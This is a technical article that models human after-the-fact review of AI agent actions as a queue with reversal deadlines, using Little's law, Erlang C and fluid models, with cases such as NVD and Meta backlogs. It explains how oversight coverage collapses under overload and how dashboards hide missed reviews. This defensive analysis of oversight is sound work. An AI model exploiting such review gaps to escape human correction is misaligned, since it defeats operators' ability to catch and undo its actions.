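# Queueing models of human review backlogs against reversal deadlines

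## How reviewing actions after the fact forms a queue with deadlines

In after-the-fact review, an automated system acts first and a person checks the action later. The check can still prevent harm if the reviewer gets to the action while someone can undo it. Reviewers cannot check everything at once, so actions wait in a queue, and the deadline for each is the point after which nobody can undo it. Mathematicians developed the theory of queues with deadlines for other problems, such as delivering packets of digitised speech over a network within a fixed time. Applied to review, the theory gives the share of actions that a person checks in time.

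AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks by calling other software, now produce large numbers of actions to review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has disclosed about the agents it runs internally. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. After further automated filtering, people read about 50 of them. Reading all 100,000 at six minutes each would take 10,000 hours a week, or 250 people working full time.

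### Approval before an action and review after it

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling agents while they run, describes a program that places purchase orders and needs a person to approve the large ones first. An order of €50,000 or more stops before it reaches the purchasing system. A manager has 600 seconds to approve, change or refuse it, and if nobody answers, the order is refused automatically. The alternative is to let the order go out and have the manager review it while the supplier will still accept a cancellation.

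Requiring approval before each action is safer than reviewing actions afterwards, but it delays the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Experienced users also rely less on prior approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent let it run without manual approval roughly 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets both trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. However, the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in unapproved actions may only reflect the time users take to change the setting.

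In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguished validating an action before it runs ("pre-facto") from validating it afterward ("post-facto"). They argued for the second because it is often easier to judge an action's result than to work out from code what it will do. They required that the system offer an undo or, failing that, a limit on the damage, such as permission to read e-mail but not send it.

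A late check is of little use if the action can't be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message comes too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agent systems it reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring records and 2 clearly described a means of recovery. The sample was hand-picked and companies may have controls they do not publish, but designers evidently write far more about monitoring agents than about undoing their actions.

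### Which actions someone can undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four kinds. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be exactly reversed by deleting it. Sending an e-mail can't be reversed, but a correction can follow, and a traveller can cancel a booked ticket for a fee; the paper calls such actions compensable. A settled payment is irreversible. The scheme draws on database theory, where a "saga" is a long transaction whose steps each have a compensating step. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly divides the actions of agents that operate screens, from clearing an unsent draft to deleting an account archive.

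*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and assigns a draft class to each of 536 tools that agents can call.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | 3.4% |
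| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: disclosure, destruction without a copy | Never act alone | 21.5% |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent or its operator already has the authority to restore that state, and that nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

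Late review is useful mainly for actions in the middle of this table. An R0 action leaves nothing to reverse, and after an R4 action a reviewer can only find out what went wrong. An operator who lets R2 actions run first, which is looser than the suggested rule, has to compensate for the action each time a reviewer objects. Some systems already route actions in a similar way. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), uploading a file always requires the user's approval, scrolling a page never does, and a language model decides whether a button click does. *Guarded Commits* (2026) puts a human barrier before actions that local rollback cannot cleanly undo, such as merging agent-written code.

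Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That figure measures how often agents take irreversible actions, whereas the 21.5% in the table is the share of tools that allow them, whether or not anyone calls those tools. The tool labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 of the ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Anthropic's figure is also limited, because a model did the classifying, the traffic came from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. The share would probably be much higher for an operator whose agents mostly write to customers.

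### From the reversal window to the usable window

The reversal window is the time after an action during which someone can still undo it without too much effort or harm. Sometimes an external deadline sets the window. Patil and colleagues give the example of e-mail, which nobody can unsend after some time has passed. Often the window closes gradually, because other people build on what the agent did.

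Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent's edit changed one paragraph, a later writer changed another, and then the saved copy was restored. This erased the later writer's work in all four test files. A merge procedure that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it left the file unchanged where both edits touched the same line. An undo that is harmless in the first minute may therefore erase a colleague's work an hour later, and the operator has to decide when an undo is no longer acceptable.

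Waiting can use up only part of that window. Suppose an action waits *w* minutes before a reviewer opens it, the review takes *s* minutes and the reversal takes *r*. The reversal finishes inside a window of *V* minutes only if

w + s + r ≤ V, which is the same as w ≤ V − s − r.

The right-hand side is the usable window, D, which is the longest an action can wait for review and still be reversed in time. With a reversal window of 20 minutes, about 6 minutes for the review and 4 for the reversal, D is 10 minutes. If review and reversal together take longer than the reversal window, D is negative and adding reviewers will not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a related condition for human oversight, that the decision window must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. According to the paper, actions that fail this condition should be governed by preset limits on the machine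 instead of going to a human queue.

### A running example

Ten people review the actions of a group of agents. Each reviewer completes 10 reviews an hour, 95 actions come in each hour, and a review has to start within 10 minutes to be useful.

| Term | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate: actions entering the review queue per hour | λ | 95 |
| Review rate: reviews one person completes per hour | μ | 10 |
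| Reviewers | c | 10 |
| Capacity: reviews the whole team can complete per hour | cμ | 100 |
| Utilisation: arrival rate divided by capacity | ρ = λ/(cμ) | 0.95 |
| Offered load: reviewers busy on average if nothing waited | R = λ/μ | 9.5 |
| Usable window | D | 10 minutes |

The backlog is the number of actions waiting at a given moment. Coverage is the share of actions whose review starts within the usable window, and the miss share is one minus coverage. If no one reviews an action before its window closes, the action stands unless the system automatically undoes it at that point.

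In theory, this team is large enough, because it can complete five more reviews an hour than it needs to. At a utilisation of 0.95, each reviewer is busy for an average of 57 minutes an hour. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, one would arrive about every 80 minutes, and reviewing it after the fact could not undo it.

### Little's law

By Little's law, L = λW, the average number of items waiting (L) equals the average arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average wait (W). If 50 actions are waiting and the team reviews 100 an hour while another 100 arrive, the wait is 50/100 of an hour, or about 30 minutes. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day and has 150 unanswered on average, and so takes an average of three days to reply.

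Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a proof that needs only a graph. Plot the number of actions waiting through a day that starts and ends with an empty queue, and call the area under the curve A. Dividing A by the length of the day, T, gives the average backlog, L. Dividing the same area by the number of arrivals, N, gives the average wait, W, because an action that is in the queue is also, at that moment, adding to its own waiting time. The arrival rate λ is N/T, so

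L = A/T = (N/T) × (A/N) = λW.

Nothing in the argument depends on the order in which reviewers take the actions, or on arrivals being steady through the day.

Little's law gives a quick way to tell when the ten reviewers are too far behind. At 95 arrivals an hour, a 10-minute wait corresponds to a backlog of about 16 actions. If the backlog averages more than that, the average action is already waiting past its usable window. A smaller average backlog does not guarantee that every action is reviewed in time, because the law relates only averages. Little and Graves give the example of a maternity ward that holds 12.5 mothers on average but needs more than 13 beds.

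### Two simplifying assumptions

The share of actions that wait too long depends on how arrivals and review times vary, as well as on the average wait. The standard starting point is the M/M/c model, where c is the number of servers (here, reviewers). It assumes that arrivals are Poisson, so an action is equally likely to arrive in any minute, whatever has just happened. It also assumes that review times are exponential, so the chance that a review ends in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. Besanson uses this model for human approval of agents' actions.

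In the example, Poisson arrivals average 15.8 actions every ten minutes, with a standard deviation of about 4, so 12 and 20 are both ordinary counts. Ten busy reviewers finish an average of 16.7 in that time, so a queue can form when arrivals run above average, even though the team has enough capacity overall. Review times are exponential with a mean of 6 minutes, so half the reviews take less than 4.2 minutes and one in twenty takes more than 18.

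The simple model uses both assumptions because they lead to exact formulas. In practice, agents often start work together and send their actions in bursts, and reviewers may speed up or slow down when the backlog grows. The simple model is a baseline for measuring those effects.

### Why coverage is the measure that matters

An average wait can hide late reviews. For example, two teams could each have a usable window of 10 minutes and an average wait of five. In the first, every action waits exactly five minutes for review, so coverage is 100%. In the second, reviews of three quarters of the actions start at once and the rest wait 20 minutes, so coverage is 75%. Besanson treats human oversight as ineffective once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can undo the action, and both teams pass that test. This weakness matters less in his own design, where review comes before the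 action and the system refuses any action that times out. When review comes after the action, each late review may involve an error that can no longer be undone.

Counting completed reviews is a worse measure. Suppose 100 actions an hour arrive at the ten reviewers, who always take the oldest action first, and the backlog holds steady at 50. The reviewers complete 100 reviews an hour and are never idle. But each review starts about half an hour after the action arrives, which is about 20 minutes too late, so coverage is practically zero.

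Specialists in queues with deadlines use the same kind of measure. Kruk, Lehoczky and Shreve (2006), in *Accuracy of state space collapse for earliest-deadline-first Queues*, measure performance by the fraction of customers who meet their deadline, rather than by delay, queue length or how busy the server is. Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues (2011), in *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging*, use the fraction of work lost to expired deadlines. Their deadline applies to the end of the job. In *Convex comparison of service disciplines in real time queues* (2007), the deadline applies to the start of service, which fits coverage because the review time is already subtracted from D.

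The 10-minute usable window, however, allows only for the average review time of 6 minutes. If review times are exponential, a review that starts at the very end of the window has a 37% chance of finishing too late. Reviews that start earlier have more time. For nine in ten reviews to finish in time even from the last permitted start, an operator would have to allow 13.8 minutes for each, which would shrink the usable window to about two minutes.

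## What happens when actions arrive faster than they can be reviewed

Suppose the operator deploys more agents and arrivals rise from 95 actions an hour to 125. The ten reviewers still complete at most 100 reviews an hour, so utilisation is 1.25 and some actions will go unreviewed. The number depends on what the system does with actions whose usable window has closed. Coverage settles at about 80% if the system removes them, but falls to zero within an hour if they stay in the queue and reviewers take the oldest first.

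### The fluid model

In a sustained overload, the simplest useful approximation leaves out chance. The fluid model treats actions as a liquid that flows into a tank at rate λ and drains at rate cμ. If the queue starts empty, the backlog after *t* hours of overload is

B(t) = (λ − cμ)t.

In the example, the backlog grows by 25 actions an hour. An action that arrives *t* hours into the overload has 25t actions ahead of it. The team reviews 100 actions an hour, so the action waits 25t/100 = 0.25t hours. For any team, the wait is (ρ − 1)t hours.

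Random variation in arrivals and review times matters less the longer the overload lasts. After eight hours, the fluid model gives a backlog of 200 actions. Random variation would typically move that figure by about 40 in either direction, which is too little to change the conclusion.

Much of the theory comes from telephone call centres, where customers may "abandon" the queue by hanging up before anyone answers. Whitt (2004), in *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments*, points out that if nobody abandons and the waiting room has no limit, a queue with utilisation above one has no steady state and keeps growing.

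### Without discards, coverage falls to zero

The wait reaches the 10-minute usable window when 0.25t equals one sixth of an hour, which is after 40 minutes. Actions that arrive later wait too long. Reviewers start their last useful review at minute 50, and after that they spend all their time on actions that nobody can undo in time.

Over an eight-hour shift, 1,000 actions arrive and the team completes 800 reviews. Only 83 of those reviews start before the reversal deadline, so coverage is about 8% of the shift's actions. An action that arrives at the end of the shift waits two hours for review.

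In general, the collapse comes after D/(ρ − 1), where D is the usable window and ρ is the arrival rate divided by review capacity. Extending the window to 20 minutes would postpone the collapse from 40 minutes to 80. With the original window, two extra reviewers would postpone it to four hours but not prevent it, because a capacity of 120 is still below the arrival rate of 125. A thirteenth reviewer would raise capacity to 130 and end the sustained overload.

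Kruk and colleagues found the same collapse in a single-server queue that always takes the job with the earliest deadline. In their limiting model, all the work is late if utilisation is one or more and the server finishes every job, including late ones. The collapse happens because the server keeps working on jobs that have already missed their deadlines, so it isn't limited to queues that take the oldest action first.

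### The discard rule

A discard rule removes an action from the review queue once its usable window has closed. In the fluid model, the rule has no effect for the first 50 minutes of the overload. By then the oldest waiting action is 10 minutes old and the backlog is about 21 actions. The system then discards 25 actions an hour and reviewers review the other 100, so the backlog stops growing.

Over the eight-hour shift, reviewers still complete 800 reviews, but all 800 now start in time because the rule stops them from spending time on actions they can no longer help to reverse.

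Whitt applied the same balance to call centres, where arrivals in a steady overload equal completed calls plus abandoned ones. He argued that centres can run for long periods with more calls than they can answer, because even a small amount of abandonment keeps the queue stable. *Convergence to Equilibrium States for Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2013) proves that the fluid model settles into this kind of steady state over time.

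The expiry rule determines what happens to an action after it is discarded from the queue. An operator can keep discarded actions in a separate log and have them reviewed when there is time, because reviewers can still find a faulty agent or an error that someone should compensate for.

### Why coverage cannot exceed 1/ρ

The 80% figure follows from counting reviewers' hours. Over a long period of T hours, λT actions arrive. If the team reviews a share C of them in time, and each review takes 1/μ hours on average, those reviews take CλT/μ hours. The team has only cT hours to give, so

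CλT/μ ≤ cT, which means C ≤ cμ/λ = 1/ρ.

When actions arrive faster than they can be reviewed, reviewers can't get to all of them, whatever order they work in. Reviewing the newest action first, or the one whose reversal window closes soonest, changes which actions go unreviewed but doesn't add reviewer time.

The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to the share of review work completed, and it applies to the share of actions reviewed only when the choice of action doesn't depend on review length. Suppose half the actions need 3 minutes and half need 9, so the average is still 6. Reviewers who take all the short ones first can handle about 108 actions an hour, which raises coverage to 87%. Every missed action is then a long one, and the long ones may well be those that most need checking.

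Kruk and colleagues found a related difference between jobs lost and work lost. In their model, the server drops a job when its deadline passes, even if the job is partly done. If all jobs take equally long, a dropped job is on average half done, so the share of jobs lost is about twice the share of work lost. Simulations with a billion arrivals per case confirmed this. Coverage avoids the problem because it counts reviews when they start, and reviewers finish every review they start.

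The table shows what the ten reviewers face at different arrival rates. Only the last column accounts for random variation in arrivals and review times, using the M/M/c model with a 10-minute usable window, the discard rule and oldest-first review.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Time until coverage collapses without discards | Ceiling, 1/ρ | Coverage with discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.02 | 8 h 20 min | 98.0% | 94.3% |
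| 105 | 1.05 | 3 h 20 min | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| 125 | 1.25 | 40 min | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| 150 | 1.50 | 20 min | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 2.00 | 10 min | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The ceiling is almost exact in a clear overload but too high when utilisation is close to one, because reviewers sometimes run out of work by chance and cannot make up the lost time. At 102 arrivals an hour, they are idle nearly 4% of the time. The collapse times in the top rows are also approximate, since a random run of arrivals could push waits past 10 minutes much earlier.

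Whitt found the same pattern in a call centre with 100 agents, where calls and callers' patience both averaged five minutes. At a utilisation of 1.02, the fluid model predicted that 2% of calls would be abandoned, while the exact figure was 5%. At 1.10, the model predicted 9% and the exact figure was 10%.

Bassamboo and Randhawa proved in *On the accuracy of fluid models for capacity sizing in queueing systems* that, when a system is overloaded, the fluid model's error in the average queue length and the abandonment rate does not grow with the arrival rate. In the example, the fluid model gives a backlog of 20.8 and the M/M/c model gives 17.0. With ten times as many reviewers and actions, the figures would be 208 and 204, so the gap would still be about four actions.

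Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the inverse of the same ratio, 1/ρ, to human review of AI output in fields such as patent examination. He divides the available reviewer time by the total time needed to review all the items. When the result falls below one, he notes, institutions may review each item less thoroughly, which keeps the number of reviews high but lowers their quality.

Naito's main concern is growth. If arrivals in the example rose by 30% a year and the team stayed the same size, the ceiling would fall from 80% to 62% after one year and 47% after two. He calculates that doubling capacity would postpone an overload by only 2.6 years at that growth rate. The growth rates are assumptions rather than measurements, but the same arithmetic applies to any team that grows more slowly than its workload.

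### Review at the last minute

Even with 80% coverage, most reviews start late in the window when the system is overloaded. If every action has the same usable window and reviewers take the oldest first, the queue grows until it holds about 10 minutes' worth of arrivals. Each action then waits for nearly its whole window, until either a reviewer becomes free just in time or the window closes first.

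*Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009) gives the general condition. Let F(w) be the share of customers who would give up before waiting *w*. In overload, the wait settles where

F(w) = (ρ − 1)/ρ,

because the right-hand side is the share of arrivals that the servers have no time for. With 125 arrivals an hour that share is 20%. If all usable windows are exactly 10 minutes, nobody "gives up" before 10 minutes and everybody does at 10 minutes, so the wait can only settle there.

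In *Fluid limits of G/G/1+G queues*, Atar, Biswas and Kaspi (2014) reached a similar result by comparing an overloaded queue with an imaginary one that has no server. They proved that, in the fluid limit, customers miss their deadlines only while the two queues are equally long. If switching off the server would not change the queue's length, the customers it serves must have been about to leave anyway.

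In the example, with no reviewers and a rule that discards actions when their windows close, the queue would hold everything that arrived in the last 10 minutes, or 20.8 actions. In the fluid model, the backlog with ten reviewers is the same. The proof by Atar and colleagues covers a single server and requires deadlines that vary; for equal deadlines, they cite earlier work by Decreusefond and Moyal. They expect similar results for many servers when service times are exponential. When all windows are the same length, the action whose window closes soonest is the oldest, so earliest deadline first is the same rule as first come, first served.

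Because a team of ten is small, random variation leaves slightly more time before the deadline than the fluid model predicts. In the M/M/c model, the average reviewed action waits 7.7 minutes, and 57% of reviews start in the last two minutes of the window. The average time left when a review starts is roughly 1/(λ − cμ), or 2.4 minutes here. It would be about 14 seconds for a team ten times as large with ten times the arrivals, so a big operation in overload has less margin than a small one.

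This matters because the usable window allows only for a review of average length. A review that starts as soon as the action arrives has a 7% chance of finishing too late for a reversal. In the overloaded queue, 26% of the reviews that started in time finish too late. Coverage is 80%, but only about 59% of all actions get a review that finishes early enough to undo them. A slow reversal would reduce this share further.

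An operator can recover some of that margin by discarding actions from the queue earlier. Suppose the system removes them after 5 minutes instead of 10. Reviewers are still busy almost all the time, so the share of actions they review barely changes, from 79.9% to 79.0%. But each review starts earlier, which leaves more time for slow reviews, and the share of actions reviewed in time for a reversal rises from 59% to 70%. Sending fewer actions to review would also shorten the wait.

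The result for equal windows doesn't hold for every queue. Whitt's companion paper, *Fluid Models for Multiserver Queues with Abandonments*, reports that performance in overload depends strongly on how customers' patience varies, and hardly at all on how service times vary around their mean. If the usable windows in the example were exponential with the same average of 10 minutes, and reviewers still took the oldest action first, the system would still discard 20% of actions. Most of these would have short windows and leave the queue early, and the others would wait only 2.2 minutes for review. If reviewers instead took the action whose window closed soonest, they would again start reviews just before the windows closed, as Atar and colleagues' result implies.

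### Growing backlogs and hidden misses

The US National Vulnerability Database is a public example of a human review queue in sustained overload. Its analysts add details such as severity scores to published records of software security flaws, known as CVEs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). A team that could just keep up in 2020 and gained no extra capacity could have covered 28% of the 2025 volume.

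In April 2026, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that the team could not keep up and that "our backlog keeps increasing too" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*). NIST previously aimed to analyse every vulnerability entry, but now adds details only to those that meet certain criteria. It plans to move backlogged entries published before March 1, 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", according to The Record.

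This works like a discard rule, although NIST chose the cut-off date itself. An old record has no reversal window and might still be worth analysing. NIST also acknowledged that its new criteria might leave out some potentially high-impact flaws. But the growing backlog was already visible, and the new category also identifies the unreviewed records.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used a discard rule that is less visible from outside. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* reports that the company began closing some content reviews automatically in early 2020 to free its reviewers for high-risk reports. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, summarises a later case in which a user reported a Facebook post three times in February 2023. Meta automatically closes any report that nobody reviews within 48 hours. It closed these without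 human review, and the post stayed up. The 48-hour limit is again administrative, since Meta could still have removed the post on the third day.

A closed report no longer counts as waiting, so a queue with this rule can look healthy no matter how many reports expire. The table compares what a dashboard would show under the fluid model for the ten reviewers after eight hours at 125 arrivals an hour.

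| Dashboard figure | No discards | Discard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed per hour | 100 | 100 |
| Time reviewers are busy | 100% | 100% |
| Backlog | 200, growing by 25 an hour | 21, steady |
| Age of the oldest waiting action | 96 minutes, growing | 10 minutes, steady |
| Actions discarded per hour | 0 | 25 |
| Coverage of new arrivals | 0% | 80% |

An operator can detect the problem from either the backlog or the age of the oldest action if no actions are discarded, but neither measure is much use once discards begin. The discard rule stops any action from staying in the queue for more than 10 minutes, so the oldest age can never exceed the limit that an operator would want to check. The average wait of reviewed actions is also below 10 minutes. The operator has to divide the number of discards by the number of arrivals to get the miss share.

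In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers can become overloaded long before any visible failure. They recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting for approval, approvals per hour, the time spent on each review and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds a set limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

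Their list suits approval before an action, where an unanswered request stays in the queue or stops the agent. For review after the fact, the list also needs the number of actions discarded and the time left in the window when each review starts. Planted errors can also expose hidden misses, provided the operator counts those that expire in the queue as missed.

Once a discard rule is in place, the size of the backlog is a particularly poor guide to the miss share. If arrivals rose from 125 an hour to 200, the steady backlog in the fluid model would grow only from 21 actions to 33, and the team would still complete 100 reviews an hour, but the miss share would rise from 20% to 50%.

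## How many actions are missed when capacity is sufficient on average

The ten reviewers can complete 100 reviews an hour, so they can keep up with 95 actions an hour. But if they review every action in order of arrival, about 36% of reviews start after the 10-minute usable window has closed. Queues form by chance, and a team with only 5% of its time to spare clears them slowly. A discard rule reduces the share of actions missed to about 2.7%.

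### The chance of having to wait

An action has to wait if it arrives while all the reviewers are busy. In the M/M/c model, the Erlang C formula gives the probability of this. It takes its name from A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. With c reviewers, an offered load of R = λ/μ and utilisation ρ,

C = (R^c/c!) / [(1 − ρ)(1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(c−1)/(c−1)!) + R^c/c!].

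The formula comes from counting the actions under review together with those in the queue. Over a long period, this total rises from four to five as often as it falls from five to four. It rises when an action arrives, at rate λ, and falls when one of the five busy reviewers finishes, at rate 5μ. The share of time with five actions is therefore λ/(5μ), or R/5, times the share with four. The same reasoning applies to every total up to ten. Beyond ten, no more reviewers can start work, so each share is ρ times the previous one. C is the combined share of time with ten or more actions.

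If actions arrive as a Poisson process, they are equally likely to arrive at any moment, so the proportion that arrive when every reviewer is busy equals the proportion of time that every reviewer is busy (Mathijsen, 2017, *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*).

In the example, C is 0.826, so about 83% of actions wait. On average half a reviewer is idle, but that idle time comes in quiet periods and the team cannot save it for busy ones.

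### How long actions wait

A waiting action moves up one place whenever any of the ten reviewers finishes, which happens every 36 seconds on average. Herzog, in *Proof of the Erlang C formula*, explains why the model needs exponential review times at this point. The exponential is the only continuous distribution without memory, so the time left in a review that is already under way has the same distribution as a whole new review. An action's wait is then a sum of identical random steps, and the mathematics gives an exact answer:

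average wait = C/(cμ − λ)

P(W > t) = C·exp(−(cμ − λ)t).

P(W > t) is the share of actions whose wait W is longer than t. In the example, spare capacity cμ − λ is 5 reviews an hour, so the average wait is 0.826/5 of an hour, or 9.9 minutes. The share that waits longer than the 10-minute window is 0.826 × e^(−0.833), or 35.9%.

Half of the actions wait less than 6 minutes, but 16% wait more than 20 minutes and 7% wait more than 30 minutes.

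Both formulas depend on spare capacity, which shrinks quickly as a team approaches full utilisation. If arrivals rose from 95 to 98 an hour, spare capacity would fall from 5 reviews an hour to 2, and the average wait would rise from 9.9 minutes to 28.

The results also depend on all ten reviewers sharing one queue. Mathijsen points out that, for the same total workload, separate queues waste capacity because one reviewer can be idle while actions wait for another. Suppose an operator assigned each reviewer a fixed tenth of the agents. Each reviewer would receive 9.5 actions an hour and still be busy 95% of the time, but the average wait would rise to 114 minutes and 87% of reviews would start too late. Even with discards, 26% of actions would be missed instead of 2.7%. An operator might still want specialists who know particular agents, but at this utilisation, dividing the work that way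 would greatly increase the number of missed actions.

### Why the average wait is a poor test

Besanson uses the same formula in his test of human oversight, which compares the expected wait with the reversal window (he calls it the "reversibility window"). If the expected wait is longer, the operator has to add staff, change what triggers a request, block that type of action or refuse requests that nobody answers in time.

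With ten reviewers, the average wait is 9.9 minutes, which is within the 10-minute window, but more than a third of reviews still start too late.

The same thing happens with other teams. If the average wait exactly equals the window, then D = C/(cμ − λ), and substituting this into the formula for P(W > t) gives a late share of C·e^(−C). This is 30% when half of the actions have to wait, and it approaches 37% when nearly all of them do. In the M/M/c model, passing the test therefore guarantees only that no more than 37% of reviews start late. Without the model's assumptions, passing guarantees almost nothing. If 95% of actions waited 10.2 minutes and reviewers started the rest at once, the average wait would be 9.7 minutes, but coverage would be only 5%.

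An operator can avoid the problem by limiting P(W > D) directly. Without discards, the ten reviewers would need a usable window of 34 minutes, more than three times the average wait, to start 95% of reviews in time. They would need 53 minutes to start 99% in time.

Besanson's paper also uses "window" in two senses. In the queueing section, it means the time during which someone can still undo an action, but the 600-second window in the purchase-order example is an approval timeout. If a manager responds too late, the company loses the purchase, whereas a late review of a completed action may leave a mistake that nobody can reverse.

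Besanson's formula for the average wait assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone deals with it. In his design, requests leave when they time out, so the formula overstates the wait for a busy team. His approval queue is closer to a review queue with a discard rule.

### How late reviews delay other actions

It is too late to reverse an expired action, but reviewing it still takes an average of six minutes and delays everything behind it in the queue.

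Without discards, the ten reviewers have a backlog of 30 or more actions about 18% of the time. When 30 are waiting, a new arrival will wait about 19 minutes, because the team finishes a review every 36 seconds. New arrivals will have a reasonable chance of starting review in time only once the backlog has fallen to about 16. But 95 actions arrive for every 100 that the team completes, so the backlog shrinks by only five an hour on average and the recovery takes nearly three hours. About 270 more actions arrive in that time, and most of them also wait too long.

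With a discard rule, such a backlog could hardly build up, because the queue would hold only actions from the last 10 minutes. There would rarely be more than about 25 of these, even if reviewers got to none of them.

Without discards, 34 of the 95 reviews in an average hour start late. With discards, only 2.6 actions an hour expire. Skipping those 2.6 reviews lets the team get to more than 30 other actions in time. Most of the late reviews in the original queue were late only because reviewers had spent time on other late ones.

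The team also has time to review the skipped actions later. This would take about 16 of the roughly 45 reviewer-minutes the team has to spare each hour.

Some reviews that start in time still finish too late. With discards, 84% of all actions get a review that finishes early enough for a reversal. Without discards, 61% do, and some of those reviews are short ones that start after the usable window has closed.

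### The miss share with discards

Comparing the same queue with and without a discard rule gives M, the share of actions missed under the rule. P denotes P(W > D), the share of reviews that start late without discards. The comparison assumes that every action has the same usable window and that reviewers take the oldest action first.

An action that the system will discard takes no reviewer time, so it doesn't delay the actions behind it. While a new arrival would wait less than 10 minutes, the queue rises and falls exactly as it would without discards. Discarding only shortens the periods when a new arrival would wait longer. The share of the day spent idle and the share spent at each shorter wait therefore grow by the same factor, k.

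This gives two equations. The share of actions that reviewers start in time grows from 1 − P to

1 − M = k(1 − P).

Reviewers now spend only ρ(1 − M) of their time on reviews, so the idle share of their time grows from 1 − ρ to

1 − ρ(1 − M) = k(1 − ρ).

Eliminating k gives

M = (1 − ρ)P/(1 − ρP).

In the example, P is 0.359, so M = 0.05 × 0.359/(1 − 0.95 × 0.359), or 2.7%. *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers* (Boots and Tijms, 1999) gives a simple formula of this kind for the share of customers lost. It is exact for exponential service times, and Boots and Tijms describe it as an excellent approximation for others. *The M/M/n+G Queue* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2007) gives a different exact formula for callers who all hang up after the same wait, which also gives 2.7%. The average wait under that model is 3.3 minutes, compared with 9.9 without discards.

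The table applies these formulas to the ten reviewers at several arrival rates.

| Arrivals per hour | Actions that wait, without discards | Average wait, without discards | Late reviews, without discards | Miss share with discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 90 | 67% | 4.0 minutes | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| 95 | 83% | 9.9 minutes | 35.9% | 2.7% |
| 98 | 93% | 27.8 minutes | 66.5% | 3.8% |
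| 100 | 100% | Grows without limit | 100% | 4.7% |

Without discards, a small underestimate of arrivals greatly increases the share of late reviews. If an operator planned for 90 actions an hour and received 98, that share would rise from 13% to 67%. With discards, the share of missed actions would rise from 1.4% to 3.8%.

At 98 arrivals an hour, the expected wait would be nearly three times the window, so the team would fail Besanson's test. Yet a discard rule would keep coverage at 96%. The test can therefore reject a workable team, as well as approve one that starts a third of its reviews too late.

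The discard rule divides the miss share by (1 − ρP)/(1 − ρ), which is about 13 for the ten reviewers. This factor is at most 1/(1 − ρ), which is 20 at a utilisation of 0.95 and 5 at 0.80. The rule therefore makes the most difference to teams that are nearly always busy. A team with plenty of spare time has few late reviews even without the rule, and recovers quickly after one.

### When actions have different windows

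Some actions stay reversible for longer than others. Zeltyn (2004), in *Call centers with impatient customers*, proved that if average patience is fixed, a call centre loses the fewest callers when all are equally patient. The same result applies to usable windows when reviewers take the oldest action first, so for a given average window, a mixture of short and long windows raises the miss share.

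If the windows in the example were exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes, the share of actions missed with discards would be 9.0% instead of 2.7%, because actions with very short windows would often expire before anyone reached them.

The average wait would fall from 3.3 minutes to 0.9, because those actions would leave the queue early. Zeltyn also proved that equal patience gives the longest average wait. An operator who watched only the average wait would think that review had improved, even though the share of missed actions had more than tripled.

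When reversal windows differ in length, reviewers can miss fewer actions by first reviewing the one whose window closes soonest, but the share they miss is then harder to calculate. Decreusefond and Moyal (2008), in *Fluid limit of a heavily loaded EDF queue with impatient customers*, wrote that nobody knew a closed formula for the share lost under this rule, except when all deadlines are equal. Researchers had to estimate the share numerically.

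### Approximations for a team that is nearly always busy

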